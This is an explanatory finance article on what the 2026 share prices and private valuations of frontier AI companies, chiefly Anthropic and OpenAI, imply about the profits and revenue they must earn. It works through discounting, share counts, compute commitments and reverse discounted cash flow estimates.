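# What the prices of AI companies imply about future profits and investors' returns

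## What a share price says about the future

Frontier AI companies train the most capable AI models. The best known are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google; and xAI, which has belonged to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX since February 2026. Investors value these businesses at hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars, although some of them have so far made little or no profit. Such prices make sense only if large profits come later. Arithmetic, most of it long established, can give a rough estimate of how large those profits have to be and how soon they have to arrive.

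### A share as a claim on profits

A share is a small piece of the ownership of a company. Shareholders own what remains after the company has paid its staff, suppliers, lenders and taxes. The company can pay this remainder out as a dividend, or invest it to have more to pay out later. Either way, the buyer of a share gets a slice of the profit in every future year, and shares in any losses.

A company's market value is its share price times its number of shares. A basic count includes only shares already issued, while a fully diluted count adds those promised to staff and others. The two counts can give very different market values. For example, *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?* (Singh, 2026) gets both figures in its title from a single prospectus.

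Investors value profits that lie years away by discounting them. *Competitive Advantage Period* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2026), a study by two analysts at the bank Morgan Stanley, reduces discounting to two principles: a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow, and a safe dollar is worth more than a risky one. The discount rate combines both in one number, the yearly return that investors require for a given risk.

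A promise of $100 in ten years is worth $38.55 today to an investor who requires a return of 10% a year. If she invests $38.55 at that rate, she has $42.41 after one year, $46.65 after two and $100 after ten. A promise of $100 in twenty years is worth $14.86 to her today. In general, a payment's value today is the payment divided by (1 + discount rate) raised to the number of years, where the discount rate is the return the investor requires. A share's fair price is the sum of all the future payments to its owner, each discounted in this way.

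### Discount rate and expected return

The expected return is what a buyer can expect to earn at the price she actually pays. It is an average over everything that might happen, in which the likelier outcomes count for more. At $38.55 the promise of $100 returns 10% a year, exactly the discount rate, and that is all "fair price" means. If she pays $50 for the same promise, she earns 7.2% a year. At $60 it is 5.2%, and at $25 it would be 14.9%. The $100 is the same in every case. This is why a share in an excellent company can be a poor investment: the excellence may already be in the price, and then some. (An overpaying buyer can still do well by selling to somebody who overpays even more, but that is a bet on the next buyer.)

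The economist John Cochrane's *Presidential Address* (2011) treats the discount rate and the expected return as the same thing. For any price and any forecast of payments, some rate makes the discounted payments equal the price, and the buyer should expect to earn that rate. A bubble is usually defined as a price above any reasonable estimate of the discounted value of future profits. In Cochrane's terms, it is a discount rate that is too low according to some theory.

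Cochrane's evidence comes from the American stock market between 1947 and 2009. When dividends were one percentage point higher relative to prices, the return over the next year was nearly four points higher. When prices were high relative to dividends, many years of poor returns followed, and dividends did not grow any faster to make up for it. For the market as a whole, then, a high price has been more a sign of low future returns than of high future profits. It would be rash to apply this directly to one AI company, because single shares show the pattern less strongly, as Cochrane said in Rational Reminder's podcast interview *(Modern) Modern Portfolio Theory*. A high price for Anthropic might reflect a correct forecast of fast-growing profits, or it might be followed by low returns, and we can't tell which from the price alone.

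The word "expected" also misleads people, because a price can be a decent forecast on average and still be a bad description of what will probably happen to the company. Suppose the $100 is really a one-in-four chance of $400 and a three-in-four chance of nothing. The average is still $100 and the fair price at 10% is still $38.55, but a buyer will probably lose everything. Real shares are rather like this. Mauboussin and Callahan report a study of American companies that started trading between 1976 and 2019, in which about 70% never earned enough, after discounting, to justify their first share price. A very small number of companies made up for the rest. Of the companies listed from 1926 to 2025, 0.7% created more than three quarters of all the wealth that shareholders gained beyond what they would have earned on Treasury bills.

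### Why the value lies beyond ten years

Anthropic, a young AI company, had about fourteen times as much revenue in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier, but still had an operating loss of over $8 billion for the six months, according to *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* (Damodaran, 2026), a valuation by a finance professor at New York University. The company reported an operating profit for the most recent quarter.

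Operating profit is what a company has left after costs such as salaries, computing and research. Interest and taxes must still be subtracted to reach net income, the part that belongs to shareholders (Fortune, 2026). Revenue earned also differs from run-rate revenue, which is a recent month's or quarter's sales multiplied up to a full year. According to the figures in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, Anthropic took in a little over $16 billion in the first half of 2026, while its run rate in July was above $65 billion. Anthropic will earn the larger figure over a year only if customers keep buying at July's pace.

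Compute commitments are contracts that oblige a company to pay for computing capacity in future years. Cirrone and Chu (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s $1.3 trillion debut buys time to pay down future AI bills* that Anthropic's commitments are non-cancelable and fall due over years and decades. The suppliers get paid before any shareholder does.

When a company is losing money now but is expected to earn large profits later, almost all its value comes from profits many years away. For example, a hypothetical steady company earns $20 billion a year forever. A hypothetical growing company loses $10 billion a year for five years, earns $20 billion a year for the next five, and earns $50 billion a year from the eleventh year on.

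| | Steady company | Growing company |
|---|---|---|
| Value today at a 10% discount rate | $200 billion | $202 billion |
| Part of that value from after year 10 | 39% | 95% |
| Value today at a 12% discount rate | $167 billion | $139 billion |

The steady company and the growing company are worth almost the same today, but the growing company's first ten years contribute only $9 billion, because its early losses offset nearly all of its gains later in the decade. If it only broke even in years six to ten, the value from after year ten would be 124% of the total. The last row shows that raising the discount rate by two percentage points lowers the value of the steady company by a sixth and that of the growing company, whose profits come later, by almost a third.

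Growth companies commonly get most of their value from the years beyond the forecast. Damodaran's teaching slides put that share at 80%, 90% or even more than 100%. Critics use this as an argument against discounting altogether, because the guess about the far future outweighs everything known about the near future. Damodaran replies that the far future starts from where the first ten years end. In the example, the $50 billion in year eleven depends on what the company builds and which competitors it beats before then.

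Phalippou (2026), in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, argues that even when the calculations are impeccable, the inputs matter far more than the mathematics, and nobody can say what the AI industry will look like in five years. He might accept a forecast for a mature electricity utility. This seems a fair objection to anyone who claims to know what Anthropic is worth. It has less force against a calculation that starts from the price, which works out the profits required to justify that price and doesn't involve predicting them. The answer still depends on the chosen discount rate and the value assigned to the distant years.

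### Excess profit and how long it lasts

A company that invests $100 billion when investors require 10% has to earn $10 billion a year just to satisfy them. If it earns $25 billion, the other $15 billion is excess profit: profit above what the capital would earn at the discount rate. Excess profit attracts rivals, who cut prices until it disappears. The number of years before that happens is the competitive advantage period. (Mauboussin and Callahan count only the returns on new investments, which is slightly stricter.)

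In 1961 the economists Merton Miller and Franco Modigliani split the value of a company along this line. Mauboussin and Callahan simplify their result to

value = P ÷ k + I × (R − k) × T ÷ (k × (1 + k))

where P is the yearly after-tax profit, k the discount rate, I the yearly new investment, R the return on that investment and T the competitive advantage period in years. The first term is the company as it stands. The second is what growth adds.

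If a company earns $10 billion and k is 10%, the first term is $100 billion. If the company also invests $10 billion a year at a return of 25%, the second term adds $136 billion if it can do so for ten years and $68 billion if it can do so for five. If new investment returns only 10%, the second term is zero, and growth adds nothing for shareholders however fast the company expands. The formula overstates the value of long advantages because it doesn't discount later years' investments. Discounting them, with investment steady at $10 billion a year, reduces the $136 billion to about $92 billion.

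Mauboussin and Callahan expect the share prices of most growing and mature companies to imply that investors have a forecast horizon of 5 to 20 years. Microsoft's share price in March 2026 implied 17 to 18 years.

After that, the company is mature, and analysts usually value it with a terminal multiple, which is its value divided by its yearly after-tax profit. If a company will earn no excess profit from then on, the multiple is 1 divided by the discount rate, or 10 at a rate of 10% and 12.5 at 8%. The growing company in the table has a multiple of 10 in year ten. If buyers paid 20 times profit at that date instead, its value today would rise from $202 billion to $395 billion, even if the company did nothing differently before then.

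A lasting advantage can justify a higher multiple of profit. In one of Mauboussin and Callahan's examples, the discount rate is 7%, a mature company's profits grow by 2.5% a year, and its new investment returns 15%. The company is worth 14.3 times the next year's profit if its advantage ends at once and 18.5 times if it never ends. If a fifth of the advantage wears off each year, which is about the average across industries, the multiple is only 14.9.

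In a winner-take-all market, one or very few firms end up with nearly all the profit. Suppose five companies have equal chances of being the single winner, which will be worth $200 billion in today's money. Each is worth $40 billion now, and four will turn out to be worth nothing. If investors price each one as the likely winner, the five companies' combined price will be several times the $200 billion that the winner will be worth.

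### Which companies the prices belong to

Anyone can buy shares in a few frontier developers. Anthropic has traded on the Nasdaq since 19 November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). SpaceX, which includes xAI, listed in June. OpenAI is still private and plans to list in 2027, according to Associated Press' *AI companies are barreling toward huge Wall Street debuts* (2026). A private company's price comes from deals with a limited group of investors, so it can be months old, and fewer people have had the chance to disagree with it.

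Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Microsoft have been public for years, but their share prices are the least informative about AI because it is only one of several businesses at each company. Alphabet was worth $4.54 trillion at the beginning of June. To estimate how much of that comes from AI, an analyst has to subtract a value for everything else. If everything else is worth about $4 trillion, a 10% error in that figure changes the AI estimate by $400 billion, nearly half the value investors recently put on all of OpenAI. Alphabet's value doubled in a year, which the Associated Press took as a sign that its AI spending is paying off so far. That is possible, but a change in the outlook for its other businesses, or in the return investors require, would also have moved the price.

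The parts of a company's value are also hard to separate in principle. Google developed its Gemini assistant in response to the threat from ChatGPT, so some of Gemini's value comes from protecting Google's search profit. Microsoft has a stake in OpenAI as well as its own AI products, so adding Microsoft's AI value to OpenAI's risks counting some of it twice.

SpaceX has a milder version of the same problem. Morningstar's *SpaceX* dealt with it by assigning probabilities to a wide range of scenarios for the AI business. It also warned that this business could destroy value for the whole company, which means the AI part of a share price can be negative.

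### The order of work

*Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* (2026), Damodaran's slides on AI as a business, describes two ways to value an AI company. The first is to forecast the company's revenues and costs and calculate a value from them. The second, called a reverse discounted cash flow, is to start with the price and work out what would justify it. Starting with the price makes sense for companies this young, because it is the only number that doesn't have to be forecast.

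An analyst starts with the price and states the share count. The price, a discount rate and a terminal multiple together give the yearly profit that the company must eventually earn to justify that price. To judge where that profit could come from, the analyst then asks how big the market is, what share of it the company needs and for how many years. Sellers like to answer with a total addressable market, the yearly revenue a company could in theory make if it captured its whole market (Fortune, 2026). Mauboussin and Callahan count only the sales that a company could make while still creating value for its shareholders, which rules out a lot of revenue that costs more than it brings in.

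Even if the market is large enough, a company must win it and keep the profits, so the next step is to estimate the chance of both. Damodaran complains that enthusiasts point at the huge market and sceptics at the huge investment, and that they talk past each other. To engage with each other, they would have to discuss the chance of winning, which depends on both the market and the investment. Once each outcome has a probability and a value, a buyer can compare the probability-weighted average value with today's price to get the expected return, then compare that with the return she requires for the risk.

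The last step is to compare AI with railways, electricity, radio and the internet. Investors also put enormous sums into these on the promise of profits many years away, and the resulting profits or losses are on record.

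## What investors paid for AI companies in 2026, and what they bought

In 2026 Anthropic and SpaceX sold shares to the public for the first time, and OpenAI raised money from private investors. Investors valued each company at more than $800 billion.

| Date in 2026 | Company | Source of the price | Market value | Shares counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Private funding round | $380 billion | Fully diluted |
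| March | OpenAI | Private funding round | $852 billion | Fully diluted |
| 28 May | Anthropic | Private funding round | $965 billion | Fully diluted |
| June | SpaceX, including xAI | Stock market listing | $1.765 trillion | As quoted at the listing |
| 18 November | Anthropic | Listing price of $83 a share | $1.10 trillion | Basic |
| | | | $1.5 trillion | Fully diluted |
| 3 December | Anthropic | Closing price of $119.68 a share | $1.6 trillion | Basic |
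| | | | $2.2 trillion | Fully diluted |

SpaceX raised $75 billion at its listing, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, and its value includes rockets and satellites as well as xAI. The December price for Anthropic comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026). *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) describes the $1.25 trillion figure that circulates for OpenAI as a reduced target for a private sale, so it is not a price that investors have paid.

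In its first two weeks of trading, Anthropic's value on the fully diluted count ranged from $1.3 trillion to $2.2 trillion. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed that day at $97.17, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Shares Plunge Over 9% After Record IPO Debut* (2026). They fell to $73.85 the next week, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), and briefly reached $123.18 on 3 December. Pejic attributes the recovery to news that Anthropic's models might have broken some quantum-era encryption, and to the company's entry into a large-company share index. The encryption news could bear on future profits, but the index entry doesn't, because funds that track an index buy its members at whatever the price is.

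Most of Anthropic's owners could not sell during those weeks. The company and its founders sold 1.127 billion shares in the listing, about 8% of the basic share count (Anthropic, 2026). Lock-up agreements bar directors, staff and earlier investors from selling until set dates. Bercea's *Anthropic IPO* gives the schedule from the final prospectus, which releases up to 315 million shares on the first day, four batches of 303 to 353 million between 15 December and 2 February, up to 1.7 billion after the annual results, and the rest by November 2027. So the people who know the company best have had little influence on its price so far. Heavy selling by them would be a bad sign, but not a conclusive one, since staff also sell shares for personal reasons, such as buying a house.

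### One share price, several market values

Anthropic's first price range was $70 to $78 a share. Singh multiplied those prices by the 13.09 billion shares due to exist after the listing and got a valuation of $916 billion to $1.02 trillion. Using the fully diluted share count, the valuation was about $1.3 trillion at the middle of the range and $1.4 trillion at the top. The final counts were 13.22 billion basic shares and 18.14 billion fully diluted shares.

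News reports mix the diluted and basic share counts. Slashdot's *Anthropic Tops $2 Trillion Market Cap After IPO Debut* (2026) put the company's value at more than $2 trillion at the opening price of $111.50, which fits the diluted count. Two weeks later *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026), in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻, reported $1.57 trillion at $118.855, which fits the basic count. A reader comparing the two values could conclude that Anthropic had lost over $400 billion, although its share price had risen by 7%. On the day of the listing, Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News* showed 7.58 billion shares next to a market value that requires 13.2 billion. The smaller number presumably covers only the listed class of shares.

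The basic share count is too low for a buyer who cares about profits in the 2030s, because staff will own many more shares by then. The diluted count is somewhat too high, because some awards will lapse and option holders have to pay to exercise their options. A yearly profit of $100 billion comes to $7.56 a share on the basic count and $5.51 on the diluted one.

The headline value of a private funding round can also overstate what the company is worth. It is the price of the newest shares times the fully diluted number of shares, which treats all shares as equally valuable. But the newest shares often come with protections that the others lack. Suppose an investor pays $1,000 for 10 new shares in a company with 90 older ones, and has the right to get her money back first if the company is sold. The headline value is $10,000. If a buyer later pays only $2,000 for the company, she gets her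 $1,000 and the older shares get about $11 each. Because the older shares lack her protection, they were worth less than $100 each from the start, and the company was worth less than $10,000.

In *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (2020), the finance professors Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev measured how far headline valuations exceed fair value. They took 135 American "unicorns", private companies with a headline value above $1 billion, read the terms of each class of share in legal filings, and valued the classes separately. On average the headline was 48% above their estimate of fair value, and for 14 companies it was more than twice the estimate. By their estimates, almost half of the 135 were worth less than $1 billion. The same correction should not be applied to Anthropic's $965 billion or OpenAI's $852 billion, because those companies are hundreds of times larger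 than a typical unicorn, and a company with many willing investors can refuse the terms that inflate the headline value. But the private valuations are still more likely to be too high than too low.

Anthropic's listing removed this distortion, because the two classes of shares that now carry a claim on its profits differ only in voting and conversion rights. The May and November valuations still aren't directly comparable, since each includes the money the company had just raised, so the price per share is a better guide. Forge's *Anthropic stock* gives $589.01 for the May round, which implies about 1.64 billion shares. By November there were roughly ten times as many, and a ten-for-one split would explain most of the increase. If there was such a split, a May investor paid about $59 per share after adjusting for it, and the price had doubled by 3 December.

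### How the bankers arrived at $83

Bankers usually value established companies on their profits. Anthropic had hardly any, so they used its revenue, including forecast revenue. *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast, sources say* (Wang, 2026) reported in August that the company was projecting revenue of $190–200 billion for 2028, and that bankers and investors were applying multiples to forecasts like this one. Looking two years ahead is unusual, but SpaceX's projections went as far as 2029.

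The multiples come from companies that are already listed. For Anthropic, the candidates for comparison were Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, and SpaceX. In August, Palantir traded at 53 times the revenue that analysts expected for 2026, and Cloudflare and SpaceX each traded at 41.6 times. If Anthropic's sales only hold October's pace to the end of the year, its 2026 revenue will be about $53 billion. At 41.6 times that revenue, it would be worth $2.2 trillion, which helps explain the hopes of a $2 trillion listing. Counting all fully diluted shares, the price of $83 a share was about 28 times 2026 revenue and less than 8 times the revenue forecast for 2028.

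This method carries over any mistake in the prices of the other companies. Palantir is one of the most expensive shares on Wall Street, and SpaceX's own price depends on forecasts of the distant future. The method also leaves out profit margins. A company worth 25 times its profit is worth 7.5 times its revenue if it keeps 30 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit, but only 2.5 times if it keeps 10 cents. Palantir spends relatively little to serve one more customer, while Anthropic's compute costs were still 48% of its revenue, according to the prospectus figures in *The Anthropic IPO Arrives* (Damodaran, 2026).

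Optimists can point out that that number has fallen from more than 250%. Wang describes them as betting that revenue will keep rising faster than the costs behind it. David Merkel of Aleph Investments, one of the investors Wang quoted, thought Anthropic could reach a $2 trillion valuation but wondered whether it would stay there.

Anthropic also prepared to tell investors that its total addressable market was more than $30 trillion a year, nearly the size of the American economy. Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic wants investors to believe its 'total addressable market'* that the figure amounts to the pay of everyone who now does the work that AI models could do. SpaceX had claimed a total addressable market of $28.5 trillion. The venture investor Alex Brunicki told Nolan that professionals would treat such a number as a kind of mission statement and build their own forecasts from contracts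 and products, while small investors were more likely to take it at face value.

Investors' demand determined the final price of Anthropic's shares. The company began marketing 825 million shares on 10 November at $70 to $78 each, and eight days later Anthropic (2026) announced the sale of 980 million at $83. The banks then used their option to sell 147 million more. Including the shares that suppliers bought alongside the offering, the listing raised $119.5 billion. Demand was evidently stronger than the bankers had first assumed, but weaker than talk of a $2 trillion valuation had suggested.

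Bercea also reports from the final prospectus that a buyer at $83 faced an immediate "dilution" of $73.30 in net tangible book value, which is the value of a company's physical and financial assets minus its debts. About $9.70 of the $83 therefore corresponded to assets that Anthropic already had, mostly cash, and the other 88% was payment for future profits.

### Revenue and losses

Anthropic's sales grew so fast in 2026 that its price-to-sales ratio is more than twice as high on earned revenue as on run-rate revenue. Its run rate was $9 billion at the end of 2025, $47 billion in May and about $81 billion at the end of October. Its earned revenue in the twelve months to September was about $35 billion. At the 3 December price, the company's value ranged from about 20 times sales (basic shares, run rate) to more than 60 times (diluted shares, earned revenue).

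The figures for 2025 and 2026 allow a comparison with OpenAI on the same lines:

| Period | Company | Revenue | Operating result | Result per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Anthropic | $4.59 billion | –$8.06 billion | –$1.76 |
| 2025 | OpenAI | $13.07 billion | –$20.92 billion | –$1.60 |
| January–March 2026 | Anthropic | $4.8 billion | –$1.67 billion | –$0.35 |
| April–June 2026 | Anthropic | $11.5 billion | +$0.97 billion | +$0.08 |
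| July–September 2026 | Anthropic | $17.0 billion | –$0.57 billion | –$0.03 |
| July–September 2026 | OpenAI | $10 billion | about –$13.6 billion | –$1.36 |

Bercea took most of the Anthropic figures from the company's filings. The first-quarter revenue is a press figure collected in Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, and the second-quarter revenue is the half-year figure minus the first-quarter one. OpenAI has published no accounts. The journalist Ed Zitron made its 2025 numbers public, and the Financial Times verified them, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The last row is based on Pejic's statement that OpenAI's operating loss in the latest quarter was 24 times Anthropic's.

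In 2025 Anthropic was losing slightly more per dollar of sales than OpenAI. Nine months later it was close to breaking even, while OpenAI still spent well over two dollars for each dollar of sales. The ratio of 24 exaggerates this difference, because Anthropic's loss was so near zero that almost any loss would be a large multiple of it. The two companies' accounts also differ because Anthropic mostly rents computing capacity, while OpenAI more often buys chips and servers (EconoTimes, *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion*, 2026). A company that buys servers spreads their cost over several years in its accounts, so OpenAI's operating loss may understate the cash it is spending.

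OpenAI's sales growth has also slowed. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, and EconoTimes reported that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections. At the $1.25 trillion target, buyers would pay 25 times that run rate, despite OpenAI's losses. That is almost as high as the multiple for Anthropic, whose diluted value on 3 December was 27 times its October run rate. OpenAI's supporters can point out that ChatGPT still leads among consumers. Pejic agrees, but thinks the lead is shrinking fast.

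Anthropic's growth slowed as well, from about 140% between the first and second quarters to 48% between the second and third. Damodaran attributes this to OpenAI winning back some market share, Anthropic running short of compute, and some companies moving to cheaper open-source models. The compute shortage would be the least worrying of these, since it means customers wanted more than Anthropic could supply.

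Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was a record $80.75 billion, while the operating loss in its prospectus was only $693 million. About $72 billion of the net loss was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. When the shares become more valuable, so do the notes, and accountants record the increase as a loss to the company although no cash leaves it. Most of the net loss therefore came from investors valuing Anthropic more highly. Damodaran's figure of over $8 billion for the half-year's "operating loss" appears to be the net loss without this charge.

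Some AI companies and their investors prefer to talk about profit before the cost of training new models. Take a hypothetical company that earns $100 and spends $24 on running its models for customers, $24 on training the next ones and $55 on everything else. It makes $21 before training costs and loses $3 after them. The $21 is useful for judging whether each customer pays for the compute they use, but it isn't available to shareholders unless the company could stop training without losing its customers to a rival with a better model. The operating results in the table include training costs.

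### The bill for compute

Published totals for Anthropic's compute commitments range from $637 billion to $901 billion. The investor Tomasz Tunguz used the lower figure when the company first published its prospectus, according to Fried's *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Two weeks later, an amended prospectus put all purchase and lease obligations at $900.9 billion, most of it for computing (EconoTimes, *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026).

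The larger number correctly counts everything Anthropic has signed, but it overstates what the company must pay whatever happens. Of the $895.4 billion total in early November, $213.8 billion depended on contractual conditions or came with termination rights, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). That leaves about $682 billion of firm obligations. Recent contracts may account for the remaining $45 billion difference from Tunguz's figure, since Anthropic signed or amended about $106 billion worth after 30 September.

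Four suppliers account for about $400 billion:

| Supplier | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Microsoft | $47.2 to $49.2 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 |

The contracts differ more in their terms than in their amounts. Anthropic owes the minimums to Google, Amazon and Microsoft even if it leaves the capacity idle, but it pays only as they deliver it (Sean 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). Either side can cancel the SpaceX contract on 90 days' notice, so at the expected peak of $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic could leave it for about $9 billion, whatever its total value.

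Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion of the total in the twelve months from the end of September 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. The money from the listing covers roughly the first year of payments, as Cirrone and Chu noted. If both figures count from the same date, payments after the first year average about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030, or 60% of the revenue that Anthropic forecasts for 2028.

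Anthropic's customers have made no such promises. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, stresses that they can leave at any time and that many pay only for what they use. Five customers brought in about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Another 5% to 7% came from customers who were breaking Anthropic's rules, and some outside experts suspect that many of these were rivals querying Claude in bulk to train their own models. But Fried reports that nearly 2,000 customers pay $1 million or more a year, and that half of the 500 largest American companies are substantial customers. Fried also reports that these large companies spend less than 0.1% of their costs on Anthropic, which leaves them plenty of room to spend more.

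Profits are very sensitive to sales when costs are fixed but revenue is not. A hypothetical company with $100 billion of revenue, $60 billion of committed compute and $30 billion of other fixed costs makes $10 billion. A 10% rise in revenue would double that profit, and a 10% fall would eliminate it. Damodaran gives Anthropic's credit rating as BB+, one step below investment grade, though he expects the company to argue that a stock market listing makes it easier to raise money when it needs to.

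### Votes and purposes

Public investors in Anthropic get a full share of its profits but very little control. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes this arrangement on its cover. Buyers in the listing received Class A shares with one vote each. The seven co-founders, through a company they own, hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body, elects most of the board. Its members are meant to be independent experts in fields such as AI safety and national security who have no financial interest in Anthropic. Class A shareholders could not replace the management even if they all voted the same way.

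Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of other people affected and against the company's stated purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. This can cost money. According to AiSeek, chief executive Dario Amodei has said that Anthropic will wait at least six weeks before starting the main training run of its latest model, in order to work on safety. Shareholders who think speed wins the market will see the delay as a loss, while those who fear an accident or a government ban more than a late product may welcome it, but the decision isn't theirs. OpenAI is a public benefit corporation too, controlled by a non-profit foundation, so future buyers of its shares should expect similar limits.

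### Suppliers as shareholders

Seven suppliers bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares alongside the public, at the same $83 a share: Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. Google and Nvidia took about $10 billion each. The suppliers' Class N shares have no voting rights. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic, a stake worth about $230 billion at the 3 December share price. Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with Anthropic and also sell Claude to their cloud customers. Those sales brought in nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026.

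Google pays Anthropic for shares and Anthropic pays Google for computing, which bears describe as money going round in a circle. The $26 billion involved is less than 3% of what Anthropic has committed to spend, so customers will have to pay nearly all of it. A supplier that expects at least $121 billion in orders can accept a poor return on $10 billion of shares, so its willingness to pay $83 is weaker evidence of Anthropic's value than an ordinary fund's. Other investors paid $93.5 billion at that price, mostly without orders to protect.

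The shareholdings also affect the suppliers' accounts. In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon marked up its Anthropic stock by $50.5 billion because Anthropic's price had risen, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. An investor who values Amazon on profits that include this gain, and then adds Anthropic's market value, counts part of Anthropic's value twice, as with Microsoft and OpenAI.

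## Working back from the price to the profit it requires

Anthropic's listing price of $83 a share valued the company at $1.5 trillion on a fully diluted basis, and almost all of that was for profits it has yet to make. A reverse discounted cash flow estimates how large those profits have to be.

### The formula

The simplest version treats the company as if it paid its owners nothing until some future year, when it is mature and sells for an ordinary multiple of its profit. The revenue it needs in that year is

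R = V × (1 + r)^T ÷ (k × m)

where V is the market value today, r the discount rate, T the number of years until the company matures, k the terminal multiple, and m the after-tax margin, meaning the part of each dollar of revenue that is left after all costs and taxes.

Suppose V is $2 trillion and r is 10%. Money growing at 10% a year multiplies by 2.59 in ten years, so the company has to be worth $5.19 trillion by then. If k is 14, it must earn $370 billion a year after tax. If it keeps 30 cents of each dollar of sales as after-tax profit, it needs $1.24 trillion of annual revenue.

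These are close to the numbers in Damodaran's slides, *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!*, which date from August 2026, when Anthropic's listing was rumoured to value it at $2 trillion. He chose a 30% margin because he assumed Anthropic could charge premium prices, and a 10% discount rate to reflect above-average risk. Anthropic would then need close to $1.2 trillion of revenue if the AI market matures in ten years, and close to $2 trillion if it takes fifteen. His results imply a terminal multiple of about 14, since $5.19 trillion is 14.4 times the profit on $1.2 trillion of revenue and the fifteen-year figures give 13.9.

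At a 10% discount rate, a multiple of 14 would suit a company whose profit grows by 4% a year forever, on new investments that return 25%. If those investments returned only 10%, the multiple would be 10, so even this fairly cautious example assumes that Anthropic will still have an advantage over its rivals after 2036.

Under the same assumptions, the listing price of $1.5 trillion requires a profit of $278 billion and revenue of about $0.93 trillion in ten years. Revenue would have to grow by an average of 33% a year from about $53 billion in 2026. The 3 December price, which values the company at $2.2 trillion fully diluted, requires revenue of about $1.35 trillion. The required profits and revenues are in future dollars. If inflation averages 2.5%, $0.93 trillion in 2036 will buy what $0.72 trillion buys now. Using the basic share count would lower the valuations and the required profits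 and revenues by about a quarter.

### Cash burned and shares issued

Before it matures, the company may spend more cash than it takes in and will probably give its staff new shares, neither of which the formula accounts for.

Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion burns $50 billion a year for five years. Discounted at 10%, that comes to $190 billion, which its shareholders have to supply. Its later profits must then be worth $1.69 trillion today, and the required revenue rises from $0.93 trillion to $1.04 trillion. Cash the company already holds offsets this. Damodaran put Anthropic's cash at $114 billion before the listing and expected the listing to add about $100 billion. Together these would cover the whole $190 billion, so the correction for Anthropic could be close to zero.

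The effect of continued losses is probably larger for OpenAI. At its fully diluted March value of $852 billion, the simple formula gives a required revenue of $526 billion in ten years. If OpenAI kept losing money at its latest quarterly rate of about $13.6 billion for five more years, the required revenue would rise to roughly $650 billion, before counting whatever cash it holds.

Bernstein and Cummings (2026), in *The Fantastical Promises of a $2 Trillion IPO*, argue that Anthropic's spending commitments make a $2 trillion value very hard to justify. They had already called the gap between AI companies' spending and their income "bubbly". The commitments are a good reason to doubt that the losses will end on schedule. But subtracting the $900 billion in commitments from the company's value, as if they were a debt, would count the cost twice, because a 30% margin is what remains after paying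 for compute. The commitments would hurt the company if revenue fell short.

New shares also raise the required revenue. If a company issues its staff new shares equal to 1% of its existing shares every year, an investor's stake shrinks by almost a tenth over ten years, and the required revenue at the listing price rises from $0.93 trillion to $1.02 trillion. One per cent is plausible. Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*, an analyst note from the data company PitchBook, estimated that share awards could cost Anthropic $500 million to $1.5 billion a quarter, which at the upper end was about 0.6% of its value per year. The forecast second-quarter profit of $559 million that investors welcomed at the time excluded this cost.

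With both corrections the formula becomes

R = (V + B − C) × (1 + r)^T × (1 + d)^T ÷ (k × m)

where B is the discounted value of the cash the company will burn, C the cash it holds, and d the yearly growth in the share count from staff awards. It is easy to count something twice here. If the company sells shares to pay for its losses, B already covers them. If the analyst has deducted share awards as a cost when estimating the losses and the margin, d should be zero.

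### Why published estimates differ

Other analysts have done versions of this calculation for Anthropic, and their answers look wildly inconsistent.

| Author | Price tested | Target year | Terminal multiple | Margin | Revenue required | Profit required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damodaran | $2 trillion | 2036 | about 14 | 30% | $1.2 trillion | $360 billion |
| New Constructs | $2 trillion | 2035 | about 13 | 10% | $3.6 trillion | $358 billion |
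| Chan Ahn, Tessera | $2 trillion | 2036 | 25 | 25% | $725 billion | $181 billion |
| PitchBook | $965 billion | 2030 | about 11 | 30–35% | $345–450 billion | $120–135 billion |

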